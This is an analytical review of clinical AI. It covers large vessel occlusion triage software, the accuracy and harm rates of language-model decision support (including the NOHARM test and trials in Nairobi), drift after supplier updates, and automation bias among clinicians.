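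The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) is a letter to health care providers about triage software for LVO. Information from hospitals had suggested that some providers did not know what the software was for. The FDA warned that using it for diagnosis could lead to missed blockages, injury or death, but gave no number of incidents. It made five recommendations:

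- Never use the software in place of an imaging physician's reading, because it only flags suspicious scans.
- Do not treat an unflagged scan as free of LVO.
- Use the software to decide which scans to read first, since this can improve workflow.
- Remember that every scan stays in the queue and that a physician still has to read the unflagged ones.
- Find out which arteries the manufacturer designed and tested the product for, from the current labelling or from the manufacturer.

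The second recommendation follows from how triage software works. It produces either an alert or nothing, and it may produce nothing for at least four reasons. The arteries may be open, the software may have missed a blockage, the blockage may be in an artery it doesn't cover, or it may have failed to process the scan. *How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke by Modern Technologies*, a review, describes a test of Viz LVO on 650 angiograms in which the software failed to process 41 scans because of metal, movement, poor contrast or uneven slice spacing. A doctor who receives no alert may be unable to tell which reason applies.

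Even when the software works as intended, a patient without an alert still has too high a risk to rule out a blockage. In the Korean study, 30% of the patients had a blockage. Each product missed nine of the 53 blockages, so between 7% and 8% of the patients it did not flag had one. That reduction in risk is useful for ordering a queue, but few doctors would send a patient with stroke symptoms home at that risk.

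In July 2023 the FDA added a study to the letter and left its recommendations unchanged. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage* (Kunst et al., 2023) tested two FDA-cleared products on consecutive emergency stroke angiograms from two centres and compared the results with those in the manufacturers' instructions. The American College of Radiology (2023), whose members took part in the FDA-funded work, reported that under certain local circumstances both products did worse than the manufacturers had stated. The study covers software that hospitals used several years ago, so it is weak evidence about current versions.

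### Accuracy by artery

The middle cerebral artery begins as a single trunk, called M1, then divides into branches, called M2. An M1 clot cuts off blood to far more of the brain than a clot in one M2 branch. For each location, the table shows the share of blockages that each of four products found.

| Study | Software | Internal carotid | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellander and colleagues | CINA LVO | 84% (T-type), 0% (I-type) | 87% | 13% (near part), 0% (far part) |
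| *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* | Viz LVO | 100% (T-type) | 93% | 49% |
| Ha and colleagues | RAPID CTA | 92% | 94% | 40% |
| Ha and colleagues | JLK LVO | 92% | 100% | 30% |

The first row comes from *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software* (Mellander, Hillal and colleagues, 2024). A T-type clot blocks the carotid artery where it divides, along with the start of both branches. An I-type clot leaves the branches open, so blood can still reach them from the other side of the brain. This may be why the software found none of the I-type clots.

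It also missed every blockage in the arteries at the back of the brain, which it had not been trained to detect. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (2026) found five studies that reported results by location, and only Mellander's examined those arteries. Doctors therefore have little published evidence on how LVO software performs in patients with these blockages.

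In *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023), Viz LVO found 58% of M2 blockages near the trunk and 28% of those further out. Not all of these misses are faults in the product. In *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software*, Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues (2022) evaluated it only on blockages of the carotid artery and M1, the arteries it was built for at the time.

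M2 occlusions are difficult for RAPID CTA partly because the program compares the volume of contrast-filled vessels on the two sides of the brain. At the threshold used in the Korean study, it raises an alert when one side has less than 60% as much as the other. A blocked trunk empties most of the vessels on its side. The two sides can look alike when only a branch is blocked, because many vessels stay full and blood may reach those beyond the clot through collaterals, which are smaller arteries that bypass it.

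JLK LVO is a neural network with no such rule, yet the two products missed the same six blockages, all in M2. Ha and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to rely on similar features. If so, a hospital that bought a second product to catch the first one's misses would gain less than it expected.

Reviews often quote a sensitivity of 69% for M2 blockages and over 87% for M1 blockages. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2026) attributes these figures to a "multi-center evaluation", but the reference it cites is a 2023 meta-analysis by Ghozy and colleagues of different algorithms for finding M2 blockages. The figures should therefore not be read as one product's performance in one group of hospitals.

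M2 results vary widely even for a single product. *Automated identification of thrombectomy amenable vessel occlusion on computed tomography angiography* (Han, Ha and colleagues, 2024) describes the development of the algorithm behind JLK LVO, which found 21 of 33 isolated M2 blockages (64%) in the internal test. *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package* (Yum, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 76% at a slightly lower threshold. The 30% in the Korean comparison appears to represent three of ten blockages, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 7% to 65%.

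Chance could therefore explain the gap between 30% and 64%, but it is less likely to explain the gap between 30% and 76%. The threshold doesn't explain that gap, because lowering it from 0.5 to 0.42 in the Korean study left the overall sensitivity at 83%. Ha's readers also consulted perfusion maps, which show where blood flow is reduced. These may have revealed blockages that are hard to see on an angiogram, making the test harder.

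Overall sensitivity therefore depends heavily on which arteries are blocked. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2021) reported a sensitivity of 98.1% for CINA LVO after excluding 28 of 406 scans, some because of movement, metal or weak contrast. A hospital that expected 98% sensitivity for every blockage would greatly overestimate how many M2 blockages the software detects.

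### What causes false stroke alerts

Narrowed arteries are a leading cause of false alerts. Fatty deposits can narrow an artery so much that little contrast passes through, and the software treats the artery as blocked. Narrowing caused 16 of Viz LVO's 31 false alerts in the test on 650 angiograms. Karamchandani and colleagues also found that it was a common cause. In the Korean study, even a moderate narrowing of M1 triggered both products. Narrowing of the brain's arteries is more common in Asian populations, so a product tested mainly on European or American patients may raise more false alerts in Korea.

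Dorochowicz and colleagues name calcification as another cause. Calcium in an artery wall, contrast dye and bone all look bright on CT. If a program removes the calcium along with the skull before it traces the arteries, it can leave an apparent gap in an open vessel. Movement during the scan can have a similar effect by blurring a thin artery or shifting it between slices. Metal coils and stents from earlier treatment can hide part of a vessel, and an artery that is unusually small from birth can make the two sides look unequal.

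Some false alerts have no obvious cause. After reviewing RAPID CTA's 13 false alerts, an experienced neuroradiologist attributed five to conditions that resemble a blockage and three to technical problems, but could not explain the other five.

Li and colleagues write that false notifications occur in up to 20% to 30% of cases. Of the two studies they cite, only Sriwastwa, Aziz and colleagues (2024), *Performance of An Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection*, concerns blocked arteries. The other is about bleed-detection software. It is also unclear whether "cases" means all scans or only those with an alert, which makes a large difference.

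| Study | Software | Scans with a blockage | False alerts among all alerts | False alerts among all scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | JLK LVO | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Ha and colleagues | RAPID CTA | 30% | 23% | 7% |
| Yum and colleagues | JLK LVO | about 24% | 25% | about 7% |
| Test on 650 angiograms | Viz LVO | about 20% | 23% | about 5% |
| Soun and colleagues | RAPID LVO | about 15% | 47% | about 13% |

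The approximate values are calculated from each study's published accuracy figures. The last row comes from *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* (Soun, Zolyan and colleagues, 2023). The 20% to 30% range fits three of the five results if it refers to alerts, and none if it refers to all scans.

Prevalence explains much of the difference between the two RAPID results. If 15% of the Korean patients had had a blockage instead of 30%, and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, 42% of RAPID CTA's alerts would have been false.

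### Does the software speed up or improve care?

The best evidence on speed comes from a trial by Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), in which hospitals switched the software on one after another in random order. Comparing periods with and without the software, while some hospitals were still waiting for it, helps separate its effect from general improvements in stroke care. *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions* reports that treatment delays were shorter with the software, and suggests that notifying the team faster may matter as much as detection. If so, any system that quickly sends images to the team's phones might achieve part of the gain.

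Results from less rigorous studies vary. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* cites a study of 115 patients in which the time between arriving at one hospital and leaving for another fell by a median of 77 to 106 minutes. Soun and colleagues compared 439 cases from before RAPID LVO was introduced with 321 from after. Radiologists' reports were ready in 22 minutes instead of 30.6, but neither the time from arrival to treatment nor patients' outcomes improved.

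These results are compatible because reading the scan is only one source of delay, and a faster report doesn't help if the catheter team hasn't arrived. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists the wait for an angiogram and the decision to transfer the patient as sources of delay.

*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) looked at several of these steps separately. The study followed 265 patients whom two Catalan hospitals transferred to a stroke centre 30 to 60 minutes away. About half were transferred before the hospitals began using an AI program in transfer decisions. The program estimated the chance of LVO from a plain CT scan as well as from an angiogram. If their own judgment also supported a transfer, neurologists could order one based on the plain scan without waiting for an angiogram.

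The time from arrival to the transfer request barely changed. After adjustment, it was 2.4 minutes shorter, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 minutes shorter to 4.5 minutes longer. The time from arrival to the start of clot removal fell by 31 minutes. One of the study's aims had been to reduce the use of angiograms, but over the same period the share of patients who had one at the first hospital rose from 28% to 81%. The share who needed repeat imaging at the stroke centre fell from 79% to 42%. The hospitals might have saved the same time by doing more angiograms without any AI.

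Disability three months later was the same in both periods. Li and colleagues likewise write that only two prospective studies of LVO triage had reported patient outcomes, and that neither found a significant improvement in disability at 90 days. They attribute this count to a systematic review, but they cite the randomised trial. Elsewhere in the article, they state without a reference that hospitals using AI achieve better outcomes.

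However, a small trial could easily miss a real benefit. According to *Artificial intelligence in ischemic stroke images*, the likelihood of a good outcome falls by 11% for every half-hour of delay. If this is a relative reduction, treating patients 11 minutes sooner (the lower end of the range that Dorochowicz and colleagues reported for Viz.ai) would raise a 48% chance of a good outcome to about 50%. A trial would need almost 10,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

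The economic case for the software depends on these unproven gains. Dorochowicz and colleagues found that cost-effectiveness evaluations are based on better recovery and wider access to clot removal, not on savings in staff time.

LVO software can also help clinicians read scans. Ha and colleagues cite a study in which residents' sensitivity for LVO rose by 4 percentage points when they had JLK LVO's output. This is a different use from triage, so a hospital whose product is authorised only for triage can't rely on such a result to justify using it for diagnosis.

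### When a late reading costs brain tissue

A missed alert does no harm if a specialist looks at the images as soon as they appear, whether or not there is an alert. Otherwise, a radiologist will still read the scan, but the harm depends on how long it waits.

In the test on 650 angiograms, Viz LVO took 5 minutes on average to process a scan and never more than 8. The hospital's usual process took 32 minutes on average to notify the team, and up to 116. If the software misses a blockage, the patient depends on the usual process. If each half-hour of delay reduces the chance of a good outcome by 11%, a patient with a 50% chance after 5 minutes would have about 45% after 32 minutes and about 33% after 116.

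A patient whose scan the software fails to flag waits for the usual process, as they would have without the software, so the miss itself only deprives them of a possible benefit. But the software can also lengthen their wait, because flagged scans move ahead in the queue. If a radiologist needs 10 minutes per scan and three flagged scans overtake the missed one, the patient waits an extra half-hour, even when all three alerts are false.

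An error of scope can add a much longer delay. If an emergency doctor takes the missing alert to mean that the arteries are open, they may not call the neurologist or ask the radiologist to hurry. The radiologist still finds the clot, but describes it in a routine report that nobody is waiting for. If the hospital cannot remove clots, the patient's transfer by ambulance begins only after that report.

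Some late readings matter less. Clot removal has no proven benefit for many blockages in smaller branches, so finding them sooner may not change treatment. Good collaterals, which often cause the software to miss a blockage, also keep brain tissue alive for longer. But this protection is not reliable, because one of the six patients in Korea whose blockages both products missed had poor collateral flow near the clot.

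The published studies don't show how often errors of scope delay treatment. *Automated vessel occlusion software in acute ischemic stroke* (2025), a review for stroke specialists, notes a "surprising lack of information" about who uses the software and how it performs in practice. The Catalan study included only transferred patients, so it would have missed anyone who was not transferred because of false reassurance. A hospital could look for such cases by finding patients who had a confirmed blockage but no alert, and checking how long each waited for a specialist to see the scan.

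## Errors of decision support built on language models

Triage software gives one answer per scan, which is either right or wrong, but a language model's answer to a clinician's question may contain nine sound recommendations and one dangerous one, and omit the most important step. Sensitivity and specificity don't describe such an answer, so researchers have to decide what a good answer should contain before they can count its errors.

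A language model generates its answer one word or part of a word at a time, usually selecting each one partly at random from the likely continuations. The same question can therefore get different answers, and rewording it can change the advice. The model also has no numerical threshold that a hospital can raise or lower. How readily it gives warnings or reassurance depends on its training and on the prompt, the written instructions it receives with the question.

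Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads the clinician's notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version showed red too often when details of the patient's history were missing. Penda had to set the alert level through the prompt, so it reduced these alerts by rewriting the prompt's definitions and examples, and had to test each wording to see its effect.

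A model's tendency to rate risk high can also be mistaken for skill. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared ChatGPT with two intensive care specialists at predicting a loss of blood flow to the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. ChatGPT gave false reassurance less often, but it also tended to place patients in higher risk categories, much as lowering the threshold for high risk would.

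### Four kinds of error in written advice

- An omission leaves out something the patient needs. A doctor asks about a patient with a sudden, severe headache and a normal CT scan. The answer recommends pain relief but not the further tests that could reveal a burst aneurysm.
- An invention, often called a hallucination, has no basis in the patient's record or in medical knowledge. The answer says that a stroke patient's clotting test was normal, although nobody has done one.
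- A wrong inference starts from correct facts. A patient went to bed well at 11 p.m. and woke at 7 a.m. with a weak arm. The answer repeats both times correctly but counts the hours since the stroke from 7 a.m., when doctors would count from the last time the patient was known to be well.
- Agreement with a mistaken premise repeats the user's own error. A doctor writes that a seizure is over because the jerking has stopped, and asks whether the EEG can wait until morning. The answer says yes, although the seizure may be continuing without visible movement.

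A clinician can catch a fabricated statement by checking it against the record, but an omission is harder to notice because there is no false statement to check.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how often 21 models repeated harmful next steps from a clinician's faulty reasoning. Keeping only the steps that appeared in most of a model's answers to the same question reduced this repetition on average. For steps that could lead to death, this filter would have removed every repetition in 10 of the models. The filter removes only random errors, and in the other 11 models some of these steps recurred consistently enough to pass.

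### How often advice could cause severe harm

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the most detailed test of harmful advice so far, which they extended in 2026. They started with 100 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, ten for each of ten specialties, including neurology. Eight language models proposed actions for each case, and physicians condensed these into 4,249 options in total. Three physicians then rated every option on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 meant that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 9 meant that leaving it out could cause severe harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

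Wu and colleagues tested 20 general or medical language models and four clinical products that use retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that they search medical articles or guidelines and base their answers on what they find. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four clinical products had the lowest error rates.

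These percentages are not rates of injury. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told. However, a necessary step that none of the eight models suggested could be absent from the list, and no answer would then lose marks for omitting it. The cases were also mostly non-urgent outpatient problems, so the results may not apply to a stroke unit.

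Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each case by changing or adding details that did not affect the correct advice, such as an old illness. Every model did worse on the variants, but the products with a search function declined less. Instructing the models to give complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical products worse, perhaps because their suppliers had already tuned the instructions. A hospital that adds its own prompt to such a product could therefore make it perform worse.

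The results also differed between generations of models. One patient had suffered a severe reaction to a cancer drug and wanted the next dose. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it and consulting specialists, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model that Google has since replaced, suggested cautiously giving the drug again.

A language model did the grading. Its agreement with physicians was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which language models that gave answers an overall score had an agreement of only 0.04. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because Wu's grader had to find listed actions in a text, which leaves less room for opinion than an overall score.

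Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians with access still scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. GPT-5.4 was a leading model in April 2026, and OpenAI has released newer ones since. The researchers scored written plans and did not measure patient outcomes.

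### Three studies in Nairobi's clinics

Most evaluations of language models in medicine are retrospective, as Sautmann and Schwartz (2026) point out in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*. Penda's clinics provide rare evidence from routine care. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients there.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when AI Consult used GPT-4o and answered only on request. Physicians found invented information in 50 answers (3.4%). In one, the model expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". Another answer treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude. This error is better described as a wrong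 inference from a correct measurement, although the reviewers counted it as invented information.

Potentially harmful recommendations were more common, appearing in 115 answers (7.8%). These answers usually suggested an unsuitable medicine or omitted a serious possible diagnosis. In 67 cases, at least part of the harmful advice reached the clinician's final notes, although follow-up found no resulting injury. In 118 cases, the tool helped reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes. Reviewers judged that 99% of answers fully or mostly followed local guidelines, so some answers that met this standard still contained potentially harmful advice.

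In early 2025, Penda introduced the version with coloured signals, which ran in the background and still used GPT-4o. It gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where clinicians had the tool. Treatment errors occurred in about 49% of those visits, compared with about 57% of visits without it.

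Such a high error rate even with the tool suggests that the raters were strict, and two raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. The raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, which can make the same care look better. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

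A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patients' outcomes more carefully. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the trial also used GPT-4o. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and in 2.0% of the others.

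The odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the effect because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

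Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Six patients in the trial died, far too few to reveal a small change in the risk of death. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o long ago, so the error rates from Nairobi do not apply to current models. They may not apply to neurological care either, because only 13% of the trial's patients had a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis.

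### Two tests of chatbots on head CT scans

Some general chatbots accept images as well as text. *Diagnostic Role of ChatGPT in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Shankar, Sakalecha and colleagues, 2026) and *Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification on CT Imaging* (Chetla, Patel and colleagues, 2025) are small studies that tested whether such models could find bleeding on head scans. Their results were very different.

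| | Shankar and colleagues | Chetla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.3, through the ChatGPT website | Unnamed general model, through a programming interface |
| Scans | 138 with a bleed, 138 without | 36 with a bleed, 39 without |
| Source | One Indian hospital | Public collection |
| Images | 4 to 6 consecutive slices, chosen to include the bleed | 1 to 4 consecutive slices combined in one image |
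| Exclusions | Scans after surgery, severe artefacts, masses resembling a bleed | None reported |
| Prompt | Structured questions about the bleed and its features | Request for a category, without worked examples |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 14% |
| Specificity | 85% | 87% |

The second model's overall accuracy was 52%. A program that never reported a bleed would have scored the same, because 39 of the 75 scans showed no bleed.

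The wording of the question strongly affected that model's answers. When Chetla and colleagues gave it only scans with a bleed and asked for the type, it reported bleeding in the brain tissue in 12 of the 16 scans that showed it. But its published precision implies that it also reported this type in about 14 of the 20 scans that did not. With the new question, the model reported blood much more often but was not much better at recognising where the blood was.

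In the Indian study, the researchers selected the few slices that contained the bleed from the well over 100 needed to cover a whole head at 1-millimetre thickness. They also excluded many of the scans that cause false alarms in practice. Even with this help, GPT-5.3 gave the wrong side of the head for 53 of 186 areas of bleeding.

Half of the scans showed a bleed. If only 10% did, as in the invented hospital, the positive predictive value would fall from 86% to 40%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

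A better model may explain part of the gap between the studies. Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 58%. But the model, prompt, images and patients all differed, so the effect of each is unknown. To separate these effects, an experiment could give several models the same complete scans and change one element at a time. It would also need to include current models, since OpenAI has already released successors to GPT-5.3.

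### Drift without any change in patients

A hospital that uses a language model over the internet may be unable to keep it locked. The supplier can replace the model, rewrite the prompt or change the documents that the tool searches. Any of these changes can alter the advice even if the patients and the clinicians' questions stay the same, and the tests for input drift described earlier would not detect it.

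Penda designed AI Consult so that models could be swapped easily, which helps with upgrades but also makes the tool's behaviour easy to change. Penda kept revising the prompt during the first weeks of use. Of the answers clinicians rated, they marked about 13% as unhelpful in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% in later weeks. The new prompts may have caused the improvement, but clinicians were also getting used to the tool.

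While Wu and colleagues were running their tests, one company told them that it was updating its system and asked them to repeat the test. They also found that products tested by hand scored lower than the same suppliers' systems tested through a programming interface. The two sets of tests were some weeks apart, so updates could explain the difference, but a hospital shouldn't assume that results from one route apply to the other.

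Changes to the documents a tool searches can matter as much as changes to the model. If the tool still finds advice from before the 2025 trials of clot removal in smaller arteries, it may recommend the procedure, which the 2026 guideline advises against for most of these arteries. Adding the new guideline could correct the answer without any change to the model, and a faulty update to the search index could undo the correction just as quickly.

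The speed of the service can also affect care. As more of Penda's clinicians used AI Consult at once, its answers slowed down, and some advice arrived too late to be useful. Penda rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

### What a hospital can fix in a contract and test itself

A hospital can ask the supplier for a named model version, a fixed prompt and a dated list of searchable documents. The contract can require the supplier to give notice before changing any of these, provide access to the new version for testing, let the hospital return to the old version for a period, and record which versions produced each answer. Without that record, staff investigating a harmful answer may be unable to reproduce it.

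A fixed model version can still give different answers to the same question, and suppliers eventually withdraw old models. The hospital therefore also needs a standing set of test cases, which it runs before launch, after every announced change, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced ones. For a stroke service, the set could include patients on blood thinners, strokes with an uncertain time of onset, and questions with a false premise. Specialists would list the required and forbidden actions for each case in advance, as in the NOHARM test.

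Testers should run each case several times. If a model omits a vital step in 20% of its answers, one run has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, while five independent runs have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). Rewording the same case in several ways would show whether irrelevant details change the advice.

Running the same cases repeatedly does not replace testing a variety of cases. If a model makes no severe errors on 100 different cases, its true rate of severe errors on similar cases could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. A small test set is best for detecting large changes and the mistakes it was designed to test for.

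The test cases should stay private. When Wu and colleagues deliberately exposed two models to the published part of their test, both scored almost perfectly on that part but not on the unpublished part. If another language model grades the answers, the hospital should also keep using the same version of that model, because an updated grader can change the scores even when the tool has not changed.

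US regulators have not yet set specific rules for these problems. In its discussion paper on generative devices, the FDA only asks for comments, so manufacturers have no new requirements to meet. If a tool falls outside the FDA's oversight because it only answers written questions, the hospital's contract and the hospital's own test cases may be the only checks on an update before it reaches clinicians.

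## How clinicians decide when the software is wrong

A hospital can test software before each update and monitor it afterwards, but some wrong outputs will still reach clinicians. Whether they harm the patient depends on whether the clinician notices them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission and omission errors. A radiologist makes a commission error by reporting a calcium deposit as a bleed because the software flagged it, when they would otherwise have dismissed it. An omission error is overlooking a visible bleed because the software didn't flag it.

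Clinicians can also mistakenly reject a correct output. After many false alerts, they may respond more slowly or not at all (alarm fatigue). Long reliance on software may also make them worse at doing the task alone (deskilling).

Better software does not necessarily reduce automation bias. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. It adds that time pressure and heavy workloads increase over-reliance, and these are often the reasons for buying the software.

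### Telling these mistakes apart

Each mistake needs its own comparison.

| Mistake | Comparison | Result that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Following a false flag | The same healthy scan with a false flag and without software | More diagnoses of disease with the flag |
| Overlooking what the software missed | The same diseased scan with software that raises no flag and without software | More misses with the software |
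| Rejecting a correct output | The clinician's diagnosis before and after seeing a correct output | The clinician ends with a wrong diagnosis |
| Alarm fatigue | Correct alerts after few and after many false ones | Slower or fewer responses after many |
| Deskilling | Similar cases without software, before and after long use | More errors after long use |

Recording the clinician's first answer helps show which errors the software could have caused. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw the software's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their own errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the software's diagnosis matched the clinician's correct first answer, so automation bias can explain at most 13. People sometimes change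 their minds on a second look, and a control group that looked twice without software would show how often.

The software's answer differed from the first diagnosis in 499 assessments. Clinicians were right in 379 of the 395 assessments where they accepted its answer, but in only 33 of the 104 where they rejected it. Professors rejected it 34% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% for residents, but only 11 of the professors' 26 rejections ended in a correct diagnosis.

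*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* is a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion from the software and made a wrong diagnosis. They corrected a wrong first diagnosis after a correct suggestion in only about 8%. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the software supported.

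### Planted errors on mammograms and brain scans

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment with planted errors, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the AI. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

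When the software's suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading. A radiologist who would rate 60% of images correctly without help might rate 80% correctly with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. Wrong suggestions would then account for only 40 points of the 60-point gap. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is also partly a matter of judgment, so wrong suggestions may have less effect on how clinicians read a clearly visible bleed.

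In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) compared how nine radiologists in Munich read 20 scans with and without a commercial product's marks. The radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, and read each scan once each way, at least four weeks apart. The product's errors were real, and the researchers chose the scans so that half had at least one false mark. The table shows how each group of three readers judged the ten falsely marked places.

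| Readers | Certain of no aneurysm, without software | Certain of no aneurysm, with false mark | Follow-up MRI advised, without software | Follow-up MRI advised, with false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 |

False marks made the residents less certain and led them to order more tests, but not to recommend more catheter angiograms, which carry a higher risk. They recommended one catheter angiogram with the software and one without. The differences in the other two groups could be due to chance.

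The software also helped the residents, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The experiment can't show whether this benefit outweighs the extra tests, because in practice far fewer than half of all scans may have a false mark, and far fewer patients have an aneurysm than in the experiment.

The study also didn't test omission errors, although the readers' comments suggest a risk. Many assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. Readers spent an average of 136 seconds on a scan with the software and 179 without it. They may have saved some of that time by searching the unmarked arteries less thoroughly.

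In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues (2025) found that AI assistance lengthened reading times for both junior and senior radiologists without significantly improving their sensitivity.

In the Munich study, experience seemed to protect readers against false marks, but only three neuroradiologists took part. In mammography, wrong suggestions strongly affected even the most experienced readers. *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a study in which years of experience did not reliably predict which radiologists AI would help. A hospital therefore can't assume that senior staff will catch the software's errors.

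*Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* shows that software can influence stroke treatment decisions as well as detection. Readers recommended clot removal without further imaging in 26% of cases with the software and 20% without it. They also detected blockages more accurately with the software, so some of the additional recommendations were probably right. The study included no deliberate software errors, so it can't show how often a false alert would lead to an unnecessary procedure.

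### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received unaltered advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

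Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). If the whole effect came from the three flawed cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the errors may have been even larger.

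As in the mammography experiment, the comparison was with good advice, so part of the gap reflects help the second group did not get. Other evidence suggests wrong advice can be worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Some physicians may have rejected good suggestions or not asked the questions that would have produced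 them.

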